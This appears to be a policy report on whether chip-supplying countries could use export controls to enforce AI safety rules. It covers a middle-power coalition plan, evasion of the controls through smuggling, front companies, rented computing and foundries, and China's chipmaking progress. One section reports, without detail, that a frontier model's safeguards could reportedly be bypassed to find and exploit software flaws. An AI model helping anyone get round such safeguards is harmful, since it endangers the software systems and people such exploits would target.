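| Taiwan | The most advanced processors | Weapons and the hope of help against a Chinese attack |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Military protection, yearly approvals for its factories in China |

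Taiwan could do the most damage by withholding chips on its own, but it is also the least able to take that risk. Doing so would also ruin its largest company, TSMC, which earned about 70 per cent of its revenue from North American customers in 2024. Leicht thinks it would be "economically suicidal" for chip-supplying countries to use their position, although he can imagine them doing it if AI turned out badly enough for them over the next few years. Brookings also advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to use their supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they need to avoid.

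The United States can add penalties unrelated to chipmaking. Brookings lists licence conditions on AI chips, stricter terms for cloud computing, tariffs on semiconductors and pressure through security ties. Japan's Noetra, a project to build AI models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so Washington could delay a national project without restricting anything Japan makes. The foreign direct product rule also lets Washington restrict what allied companies sell to others, and the MATCH Act would strengthen that power.

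The United States has used this kind of pressure under presidents of both parties. Calcara and Meyers (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, describe American efforts to get European governments to control exports by Zeiss, Trumpf and the chemical company BASF, which supply parts or materials for ASML's machines. They also report that the EU agreed to buy large numbers of American AI chips and invest hundreds of billions of euros in the United States to avoid higher tariffs and export controls. A government that has just made such a deal is unlikely to threaten an embargo over AI safety.

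### A coalition of middle powers

In 2025 Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign on AI risk, proposed that countries do this together. Their plan is for middle powers, countries with some economic or military power but less than the United States or China. It aims to stop anyone, including the two superpowers, from building superintelligence, and it assumes that neither superpower joins at first.

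The agreement would take effect when its signatories had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. They would then control exports of AI hardware and software, and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. If a state continued dangerous AI research outside an agreed inspection system, the members would escalate penalties from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.

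In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right to self-defense. They would publish each threshold in advance and act at the same time, so a superpower would have to spread its retaliation across all of them.

The starting threshold works like the ratification thresholds in environmental treaties, since no state has to confront Washington while the group is small. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together have roughly 7 per cent of world output and less than 3 per cent of world population, far below the threshold. Adding the rest of the EU would bring output to about 24 per cent, which is enough, but population to only about 8 per cent. India alone would make up the population shortfall. Without India, adding Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together would barely be enough.

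The threshold is the wrong test for a chip club, because a group with India and the whole EU but without Taiwan could meet it and still have little control over the supply of processors. A threshold that required the countries controlling each chokepoint to join would fit better, but any one of them could then prevent the agreement from taking effect.

The import restrictions would hurt members a lot, because businesses across Europe and Asia use American AI models every day. Chinese developers offer cheaper models that users can download and run themselves, but China would be outside the coalition too. A member would have to give up both American and Chinese models or accept a large gap in its ban.

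The plan also gives members strong reasons to leave. Suppose American retaliation costs each member 4 units a year, and each would gain 10 if the United States gave in. A member that leaves avoids the cost and still gains if the others succeed. It does better by staying only if its departure would lower the chance of success by more than 40 percentage points. If the United States also offers it a trade deal worth 2, the threshold rises to 60 points. Taiwan might believe its departure would lower the chance that much, but Portugal would not.

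The plan's supporters accept that the United States could put pressure on members one at a time, and suggest very heavy penalties for leaving. They also think the members would need to believe sincerely that superintelligence threatens their survival. That belief would raise the gain from success far above 10, but few governments seem to hold it yet. Leicht praises the plan as an honest account of what it would take to coerce the superpowers, but considers it impossible to sell to governments for the same reason.

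Weaker versions have more support. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Norway and Finland led a statement in autumn 2026 by 20 countries and the EU, calling for measures to control frontier models. The signatories include Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that middle powers make access to their combined markets depend on mandatory testing before release and independent audits.

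Requiring products to pass a test before sale would be much cheaper to carry out than a chip embargo, because companies that passed could keep selling. They might also test once for all their customers instead of making separate products. But the draft State Department letter against "duplicative" initiatives doesn't mention China, and its wording is broad enough to cover a testing agreement among American allies.

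### The June 2026 directive

The Commerce Department directive that led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for everyone showed America's allies that Washington could restrict AI models as well as chips. The department's letter of 12 June required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026).

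Officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might have let users find and exploit software flaws. An Amazon researcher's warning reached them through the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said other companies' models could do the same things. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the government did not publish its letter and that the reason for the letter remains disputed. One report suggested that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

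On 26 June the department exempted a list of trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. Anthropic described them as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the government lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The episode lasted 18 days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

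National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes what it calls the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Allied governments probably worry most about the wording of the controls, which treated a Dutch engineer and a Chinese one alike. American organisations were also the first to regain access. A member that challenged Washington over safety rules could lose American models as well as chips, perhaps overnight.

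The directive is also the closest the US government has come to enforcing a safety rule on a frontier developer. Officials believed that a model's safeguards had failed, and within days they forced the company to act. On 26 June another American developer said that, at the government's request, it would release new models first to a small group of partners. American companies will apparently accept official checks before release, at least when the government might otherwise block their sales.

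Export controls are a poor basis for a general safety rule, however. The legal theory was new, since BIS had not previously treated access to a model as an export. Even if courts accepted the theory, the rule would not stop an American company from training a dangerous model or letting American citizens use it. The United States would need a law on training and testing to bind its own developers.

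### If the rules also bound China

Trump's objection to AI rules is mostly about China. He told CBS in November that he did not mind guardrails but opposed rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position", according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He also said that China has no guardrails, as Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports. That is wrong, because China has security assessments for public chatbots. But his objection suggests he might accept rules that clearly applied to Chinese developers too.

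*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect the members to accept the rules. It argues that a race to superintelligence is so costly and dangerous that each superpower would prefer mutual restraint if it could verify that the other was holding back.

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to the United States, a race by both is worth 4, racing alone is worth 8, and holding back alone is worth 0. The United States should then hold back if it thinks China is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Inspections could raise its confidence to that level. But if racing alone is worth 12, the United States does better by racing whatever China does, so inspections don't help. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a government thinks it would gain by building superintelligence first, and whether it could control what it built.

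*The Manhattan Trap* predicts that inspectors will be able to tell such a project from ordinary AI work as long as the project needs the very largest data centres. It warns that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with far less computing.

The same rule can affect members unequally. A limit on the size of training runs would take away the main advantage of the country with more chips, so the United States would give up more than China. Equal duties to test models and report incidents would burden the United States much less than such a limit, and they are already close to what the FRONTIER Act would require.

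The two governments are talking about the easier part. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments planned to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. At the same summit Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", so he would probably be more willing to sign a deal with Xi than to join an international agency.

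MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares an agreement led by the United States and China to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the one between Britain and the Soviet Union against Germany. Such alliances depend on both sides seeing the same threat, but Trump has called the fear of AI taking over a "hoax".

If the United States made a deal with China, the other four members might find that it promised China machines that the United States had spent years forcing them to withhold. Calcara and Meyers report that European leaders already worry that any part of American policy could change in a bargain with China. The four would have more influence if they offered to help enforce the deal, for example by having ASML stop servicing machines in China when inspectors found a violation. The United States would then have a reason to consult them, because Dutch cooperation would make it easier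 to trust that China was complying.

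## How outsiders get round the controls

Even if the members kept their own rules, outsiders could still get some of the club's chips without meeting its conditions. This evasion accounts for part of s, the share of access an outsider can replace. Chips the outsider makes at home also raise s, but customs officers cannot stop those. Backfilling by allied companies is lawful, so it is a matter for the members' governments.

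Outsiders evade the present controls by smuggling chips, buying them through front companies or foreign subsidiaries, renting computing abroad, and getting foundries to make chips without knowing who the customer is. Nobody has a reliable total for any of these methods, but their rough sizes are clear enough to compare.

### Smuggled chips

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to infer it from reported deals and other market evidence. The Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025. If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000 to $60,000, $1 billion would buy 17,000 to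 25,000 chips. That is a rate of 67,000 to 100,000 a year, which falls within the CNAS range.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Even the lowest estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 could therefore be enough for one developer. Running at full speed in one place, 10,000 H100s would complete 10^26 calculations in about 116 days, and 140,000 would take about eight. In practice, smugglers sell to many buyers, and scattered chips are of little use for a large training run.

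Legal sales were not much larger, at least by calculating speed. Analysts thought Nvidia sold about a million H20s in China in 2024. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's total processing performance, so a million of them equal roughly 150,000 H100s. Smuggling at the median estimate would have nearly doubled that supply. (The H20 does better at running models, because it has fast memory.)

The first chips an outsider gets are also probably worth the most. In the earlier example, the outsider refused the club's condition once it could replace about 56 per cent of the value of access. If, for illustration, four times as many chips are worth twice as much, it could do that with only 32 per cent of the chips.

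Applying this to China takes some guesswork. The US approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies in six months, so China might want 1.8 million a year. In that case, 140,000 smuggled chips would be 8 per cent of the number it wants but would give it 28 per cent of the value. With 400,000, it would have 47 per cent of the value. Adding the 200,000 chips that Washington thought Huawei could make in 2025 would take China just past the point where it prefers to refuse. Smuggling at the median rate would weaken the club's threat considerably, but would not be enough to defeat it without other sources of chips.

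### Front companies and foreign subsidiaries

In the largest publicly known cases, a company outside China bought the chips openly. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two others with routing about $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to China through a front company in South-East Asia, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. At the same rough prices, the servers would hold 42,000 to 63,000 chips. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which says it was a victim. The charges are still unproven, and Liaw's trial is due in March 2027.

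Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the Nvidia scandal, may have handled a similar amount. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* recounts an October 2025 claim that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China, perhaps 33,000 to 50,000 of them. The headline of another investigation, carried in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, puts sales to China linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, at more than $7 billion. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Both cases overlap with the smuggling estimates, so adding them all up would count some chips twice.

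Ownership rules are supposed to catch such arrangements. Because the Entity List applied only to the parties it named, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a rule in September 2025 that extended it to companies at least half-owned by listed parties. Six weeks later, Washington suspended the rule as part of its trade truce with China. The suspension was to last until 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it (BIS, 2025). A safety club led by Washington might also give up enforcement measures in trade negotiations.

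The rules on AI chips are stricter, because they depend on where a company's parent is based. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The requirement dates from 2023, but the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule had made its status unclear. But a front company hides its owner, so investigators have to find out who controls it.

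### Rented computing

A Chinese developer can rent chips in Malaysia without bringing them into China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened. Many of their new data centres sold computing to Chinese customers.

Until November 2026, renting chips in third countries to companies headquartered in China looked legal. An October 2023 rule restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not specify whether renting out the chips counted. BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access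 Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule always covered such services. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data centre deals contestable, and a company that relied on the old advice would have a good defence in court.

An outsider that rents the club's chips without meeting its conditions regains some of the computing power it lost. This weakens the club's leverage, and whether the rental is legal makes little difference.

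There is no good estimate of how much computing Chinese companies rent. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips overseas. A201, a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars of Nvidia servers, is expected to serve a Chinese technology giant (Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*, citing The New York Times). Servers worth that much could contain anywhere from 3,300 to 22,500 chips.

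Chinese tenants could rent large numbers of chips in countries that import them legally. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, reports that the American agreement with the United Arab Emirates allows for 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If Chinese tenants rented 5 per cent of one year's supply, they would have 25,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 calculations in about 46 days. Unlike smuggled chips, these would be together in a data centre, connected by fast links.

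The club can stop outsiders from using rented chips more easily than smuggled ones, because the provider can see who the customer is and cut off access.

### Chips made for a hidden customer

The largest known case involved chips that TSMC made itself. In October 2024 the analysis company TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a logic die made by TSMC, although American rules had barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips since 2020. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, TSMC stopped supplying it, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

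Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies used in Huawei's Ascend chips and that Huawei had received them. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated nearly three million. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies and has about 80 per cent of an H100's calculating speed. If Huawei lost a quarter of the chips in packaging, two million dies would give it the equivalent of 600,000 H100s on paper. Three million dies without losses would give it the equivalent of 1.2 million.

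That is at least four times the median estimate for a year's smuggling. Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory to finish the chips, which limits how many it can use. But the case suggests that deceiving one foundry can weaken the controls more than many smugglers can.

A foundry is also much easier to supervise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip. They can overcome the presumption if, for example, the designer is on an approved list or a trusted packager confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

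The November 2026 rule removed some of these options for designers in countries that face licence requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that companies based in Israel can no longer qualify as "authorized" designers and will have trouble immediately unless BIS has already approved them. Checks strict enough to catch another company like Sophgo will also hinder honest designers in friendly countries.

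### How the channels compare

The table converts each estimate into H100s and gives the time those chips would take to do 10^26 calculations if they were all in one place and running at full speed. Conversions from dollars use a rough price of $40,000 to $60,000 a chip.

| Channel | Estimate | Basis | Time for 10^26 calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling into China, 2024 | 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand; median 140,000 | Reported deals and market evidence (CNAS) | 116 days at the low end, 8 at the median |
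| Alleged Supermicro scheme | 42,000–63,000 chips | $2.5 billion in charges (NDTV Profit) | 18–28 days |
| Megaspeed | 33,000–50,000 chips | $2 billion in an outside investigation (Tom's Hardware) | 23–35 days |
| Rented computing, one planned site | 3,300–22,500 chips | "Hundreds of millions" of dollars (Hindustan Times) | 51–350 days |
| TSMC dies for Huawei | Equivalent of 600,000–1.2 million H100s | Officials' and researchers' counts of dies | 1–2 days |

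The chips in any row would be enough for a frontier training run, given enough time, but none of the totals comes close to the 14 million AI chips that American companies expected to deploy in the United States in 2025. Evasion can therefore let Chinese developers keep training frontier models even though they remain far behind in total computing power. This may be tolerable for a policy that aims to preserve an American lead, but it is worse for a safety club, because a reckless developer needs only one large run to build a dangerous model.

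### The remote access rule of November 2026

The main current control on rented computing is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will rent more than a set amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case.

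The threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, applies to one data centre or to several that operate as a single system. The rule also covers later changes of use, so the owner of chips already in Malaysia needs permission before renting a Chinese company more than the threshold allows. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, after which they could face export restrictions.

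Exporters must keep records of how each data centre checks its customers' ownership. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre's refusal to answer is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping anything. This moves much of the investigation from a small agency to companies that want to make the sale.

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil exempts companies with American parents if they file reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose status in the American export system, and BIS can extend the licence requirement to more such countries. Holland & Knight adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates now also need a licence, except in transactions among approved companies.

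The rule has at least two weak points. At full speed, 750 H100s would need more than four years for a training run of 10^26 calculations, but only about 46 days for a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. The threshold would therefore suit a club that limited the largest runs, but not one that adopted MIRI's limit of 10^24. The rule also assumes that developers need their chips to be closely linked. Barnett warns that advances in distributed training could let them combine many small clusters, each within the rules.

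Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see, are also exempt. ByteDance and Alibaba depend on these systems, which can run on the same chips that train frontier models. To tell exempt work from frontier training, a data centre's operator would have to know what a tenant was computing as well as who the tenant was.

The rule could still be useful to a safety club because a government must approve or refuse large rentals. The government could make approval depend on the customer registering its training runs and letting outsiders test the model. BIS does not mention this, but it would require a change in the licence conditions rather than a new system.

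### Investigators, courts and Megaspeed

BIS has limited resources to enforce the controls. Its budget was about $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year, though Congress has since raised it, and it had fewer than 600 employees to cover exports of every kind. The alleged Supermicro scheme alone was worth 13 times that budget. In 2025 the bureau had about a dozen officers stationed abroad, one of whom covered both South-East Asia and Australia.

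Prosecutors have become more active. By November 2026 they had charged 17 people in six investigations over the smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports the recent arrest of a Californian man accused of smuggling more than $300 million of Nvidia chips, perhaps 5,000 to 7,500 of them. The Commerce Department claims an eighteenfold increase in export control fines compared with the Biden administration. That figure covers every kind of export control case, and a few large settlements could account for much of it. In July 2025, for example, the software company Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.

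The Megaspeed investigation shows how slowly the system can work. The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department described it publicly while it was still open, which is unusual, and Legal 500 summarises their timeline. Commerce began looking at the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, American agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the case.

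Tom's Hardware cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after that listing. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission. Washington blacklisted Megaspeed only in November 2026. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no public charges as of 1 December. If a chip is useful for about four years, a smuggler's customer can use it for half its working life before a two-year investigation leads to any action.

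Part of the delay was political. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). *KI-Chip-Exportregeln* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December. The remote access rule came from the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS normally writes such rules and had to issue this one.

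Washington also needs help from the countries where the intermediaries operate. Singapore's police found too little evidence to charge anyone with making false statements about server purchases, according to NTV's *Nvidia CEO'su istifa etmişti. Megaspeed dosyası kamuoyuna açıldı* (2026). They warned Alice Huang for playing down her role in Megaspeed, and the government barred her from returning while it investigates the company and six people. Breaking American law is not automatically a crime in Singapore. A club could ask these countries to make evading its rules a crime under their own laws.

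### Chip registries and location checks

Investigators could use the ownership registry Belfield proposes to trace a smuggled chip back to its last honest owner. Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be much easier than tracking those already sold, because so few plants make chips. Smugglers leave no reliable records, so the chips they have already moved might never appear in a registry.

Some governments have begun to collect similar information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Power use helps to check the import figures, because a data centre that reports 20,000 chips but uses only enough electricity for 5,000 has probably sent the rest elsewhere.

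Location verification would show roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each millisecond of the round trip adds at most 100 kilometres to the chip's possible distance from the server. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in China, whose nearest large island is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. The owner can delay the answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner.

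The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a mechanism for checking their location before they are exported. This requirement would take effect within 180 days of the Act becoming law. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved or that somebody had tampered with it. Nvidia has since developed optional software that lets data centres check where their chips are, so securing the cryptographic keys is a bigger obstacle than the basic technology.

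Nvidia objects to compulsory hidden controls, arguing in August 2025 that a remote "kill switch" would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology. This objection is strong against chips that a government can disable but much weaker against chips that only answer location requests. Buyers may not see much difference between the two. When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, they cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features, and other governments may not want a foreign power to know where their computers are. Egan recommends technical solutions that protect privacy. For example, a local body could run the servers that check locations and tell the club only that a chip was still in the right country.

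Neither measure would do much about rented computing, because a company in Hangzhou can train a model on chips in Johor that pass every location check.

### Would a safety club face more evasion?

The present rules aim mainly at China and about 20 other countries under American arms embargoes. A safety club would also have to withhold chips from any other state that refused its condition. If Indonesia refused, Indonesian buyers would have a reason to smuggle chips, and Malaysian or Singaporean companies would have another nearby market for smuggled chips. Investigators would also have to keep track of which states had joined or left.

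The extra volume would probably be small. China wants far more chips than any other likely outsider, so total evasion depends mainly on whether China complies. If China refused, the club would face roughly the same problem as today. If it complied, most Chinese companies could buy chips legally and would have little reason to pay smugglers.

A legal route would also make smuggling less profitable. A smuggler who sells chips for 50 per cent more than they cost can lose a third of the shipments and still break even, leaving aside the risk of prison. If legal sales cut the markup to 10 per cent, losing one shipment in eleven would wipe out the profit. The H200 sales of 2026 did not test this, because Beijing kept most of the chips out.

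States that complied would also have a reason to help with enforcement. China can do a lot to police the chip trade when it wants to. In 2025, according to the Financial Times, its customs officers began looking for Nvidia chips at major ports, mainly to push companies towards Chinese ones. Malaysia and Singapore would police their data centres more willingly if their own chip supply depended on it. BIS already threatens host countries that tolerate evasion, but it offers them little for preventing it.

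The remaining evasion would be harder to tolerate, however, because a complying government, or a company within its borders, would want unrecorded chips mainly for work that inspectors would forbid. By an earlier calculation, 3,200 hidden H100s could perform 10^26 operations in a year. That is about 2 per cent of the median estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2024, and the chips already there would keep working after China signed.

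A club that only needs leverage over China could probably tolerate tens of thousands of smuggled chips a year, but one that wants to rule out secret training runs could not, at least until the existing chips wore out. The second club would also have more reason to offer an amnesty to owners who declared their chips, because those who feared prosecution would keep theirs hidden.

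## How long the control over chipmaking would last

A club that stopped all smuggling could still lose its leverage if outsiders learned to do without the members' chips. Erosion is the growth over time in s, the share of access that an outsider can replace. In the earlier example, the outsider complies until s reaches about 0.56, so how long the club keeps its leverage depends on where s starts and how fast it rises.

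China is the only state outside the club with a realistic chance of building a complete chip industry. If it succeeded, it could also supply other states that refused the club's conditions, so Chinese progress would eventually weaken the club's threat to withhold chips from any of them.

### Huawei's AI chips and their memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 estimate fits fairly well with the research firm IDC's count of 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in the first half of that year, reported in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. The US government's estimate of at most 200,000 for 2025 now looks much too low.

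Chip counts overstate Huawei's computing capacity relative to Nvidia's, because each Huawei chip is much weaker. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia. That is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total, or at most 6 per cent if the estimates understate Huawei's share. In theory, 880,000 H100s could still finish a training run of 10^26 calculations in about 32 hours, but Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

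Much of the 2026 output also depends on foreign memory that China cannot easily buy again. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Chips with stockpiled or smuggled memory account for more than two fifths of the computing power that Huawei will produce in 2026. Half of the 1.5 million chips don't need this memory because they use a slower kind, which makes them suitable for reading a user's prompt but not for writing the answer.

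China's replacement for foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has to come mainly from CXMT, its largest memory maker. Epoch AI cites a forecast that CXMT will increase the number of HBM wafers it starts each month from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even so, if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

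How much these chips add to s depends on what the club offers. Suppose again that four times as many chips are worth twice as much. If China wanted only the 1.8 million chips a year that American approvals suggest, Huawei would already supply about 70 per cent of the value of access, and China would refuse the offer. But China would want far more if it could freely buy Nvidia's newest chips. Nvidia said in 2023 that China had historically brought in 20 to 25 per cent of its data centre revenue. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be equivalent to 4.6 million H100s. If China wanted that many, Huawei would supply 19 per cent of the computing power and 44 per cent of the value.

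The table extends this calculation to 2030, using Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's output and assuming that China would buy a fifth of Nvidia's.

| Year | Huawei's output, in H100s | A fifth of Nvidia's output | Share of value replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, with foreign memory | 0.88 million | 4.6 million | 44% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | About 20 million | About 22% |
| 2030, optimistic for China | 12–18 million | 20–40 million | 55–95% |

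The 2028 row leaves out smuggled memory and chips with slower memory, so the true share is probably higher. The 2030 row assumes that Chinese memory production grows very rapidly and that Nvidia's output either stays at its 2028 level or doubles. Both rows are rough, but they suggest that the club's control may stop eroding for a time after 2026 and then erode faster. Its leverage over China could be greatest in 2027 and 2028, after the stockpile has gone and before CXMT catches up.

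A club that offered China only older chips would gain little from its control over chipmaking. China cannot match the newest chips, but those are the ones the US Congress is least willing to sell.

### Advanced chips without EUV

SMIC makes Huawei's processors with DUV machines. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. A teardown of a phone processor made with SMIC's process found denser circuits than before but still a large gap in efficiency (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the 5-nanometre generation before 2030.

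Large chips are especially hard to make on such a process. The yield, or share of chips on a wafer that work, falls quickly as chips get bigger, because a bigger chip is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, but only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre chips would work at the same defect density. By the same formula, the yield would be about 18 per cent for the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's 2025 flagship and 35 per cent for the 400-square-millimetre dies in its successor. Huawei probably made the dies smaller for this reason, though doing so reduced the computing power of each chip.

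Analysts disagree about whether SMIC or the memory makers limit China's output of AI chips. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider SMIC's capacity a more immediate limit than chip design. But SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC's advanced capacity will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and that Huawei needs at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of dies. Both could be right if Huawei gets most of what it needs while smaller Chinese designers compete for the rest.

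Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack layers of circuits. Stacking two layers nearly doubles the number of transistors in the same area without finer printing. The company calls this LogicFolding and has started with phone chips. It expects its first stacked AI chip in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to stack denser circuits.

Export controls mostly do not cover the machines that bond chip layers. Epoch AI reports that the Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of one type, earned 45 per cent of its revenue in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half of the year. A club that did not control these tools would leave open one of the few routes to better chips that do not need EUV machines.

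### When China could make its own lithography machines

In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines. The plan is to make five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, according to The Standard's *Inclusive governance takes center stage*. James (2026) notes in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that ASML ships about 130 a year. Factories may need many months to prepare the Chinese machines for volume production, and the machines contain some critical parts from Japan, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*. Japan could therefore slow the programme by restricting exports of those parts.

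China also has a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, cites a Reuters investigation that found a team including former ASML engineers had completed it in early 2025, partly with components from older ASML machines. It produces EUV light but had made no working chips when Reuters reported on it. The official target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

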